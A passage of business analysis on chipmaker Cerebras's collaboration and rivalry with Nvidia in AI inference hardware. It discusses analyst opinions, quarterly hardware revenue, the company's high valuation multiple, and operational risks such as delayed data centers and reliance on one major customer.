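Cerebras is now both a rival to Nvidia and a supplier of a complementary part. In the combined system, GPUs process prompts and Cerebras wafers generate replies, so more sales of either can lead to more sales of the other. But if a customer uses Nvidia's GPUs for both jobs, or adds the LPX to them, Cerebras sells nothing.

Each company has alternatives to the other. Cerebras can use AMD's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium for prefill, and Nvidia can offer its own chips for decode. Nvidia has the stronger position because Cerebras accounts for a tiny part of its business, while Nvidia's approval could influence many of Cerebras's potential customers. If Cerebras adopted NVLink Fusion, it would also depend on Nvidia for the links between its machines and the GPUs.

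Supporters see the collaboration as proof that the wafer works. Tom O'Malley, an analyst at the bank Barclays, wrote that it further disproved the idea that Cerebras's product was a passing success or technologically flawed, and that it gave the company access to more customers. Nvidia's engineers probably examined the machines closely before agreeing to a multiyear plan. But Barclays was one of the banks that sold Cerebras's shares in May, and a compatible product does not guarantee a large order.

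Feldman also told analysts in November that long waits and higher prices for GPUs were creating an opportunity for Cerebras, particularly in hardware sales. Third-quarter results partly support this. Core hardware revenue was $86 million, well above the $64.6 million analysts expected but about 11% below total hardware revenue a year earlier. GPU shortages may bring in customers who care little about speed, and Cerebras could lose them once Nvidia catches up with demand.

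The sceptics' best evidence is Cerebras's high valuation relative to its earnings. Reuters reported that the shares traded at about 53 times the profit analysts expected over the next 12 months, compared with 25 times for AMD and 10 for Nvidia. That multiple implies that analysts expected a profit of around half a billion dollars, although Cerebras's operations were still losing money in the third quarter. The 13 analysts covering the shares nevertheless rated them "buy" on average, with a median price target of $207.

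The forecast is possible if revenue triples and costs grow much more slowly. It leaves little room for the problems Cerebras already has, including late data centers, falling margins and one dominant customer. The Nvidia collaboration could eventually reduce its dependence on that customer by bringing in other buyers. It does little about the delays or margins, since Cerebras still has to find buildings for most of OpenAI's 750 megawatts and now has to fit Nvidia's racks in them too.

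Cerebras can remain a successful specialist without taking much of Nvidia's market, but its wafers must stay far enough ahead of both GPUs and the Groq racks that customers will accept a second supplier. Its agreements with AMD and Amazon help because they let it keep selling combined systems if Nvidia decides to favor its own chips for decode.
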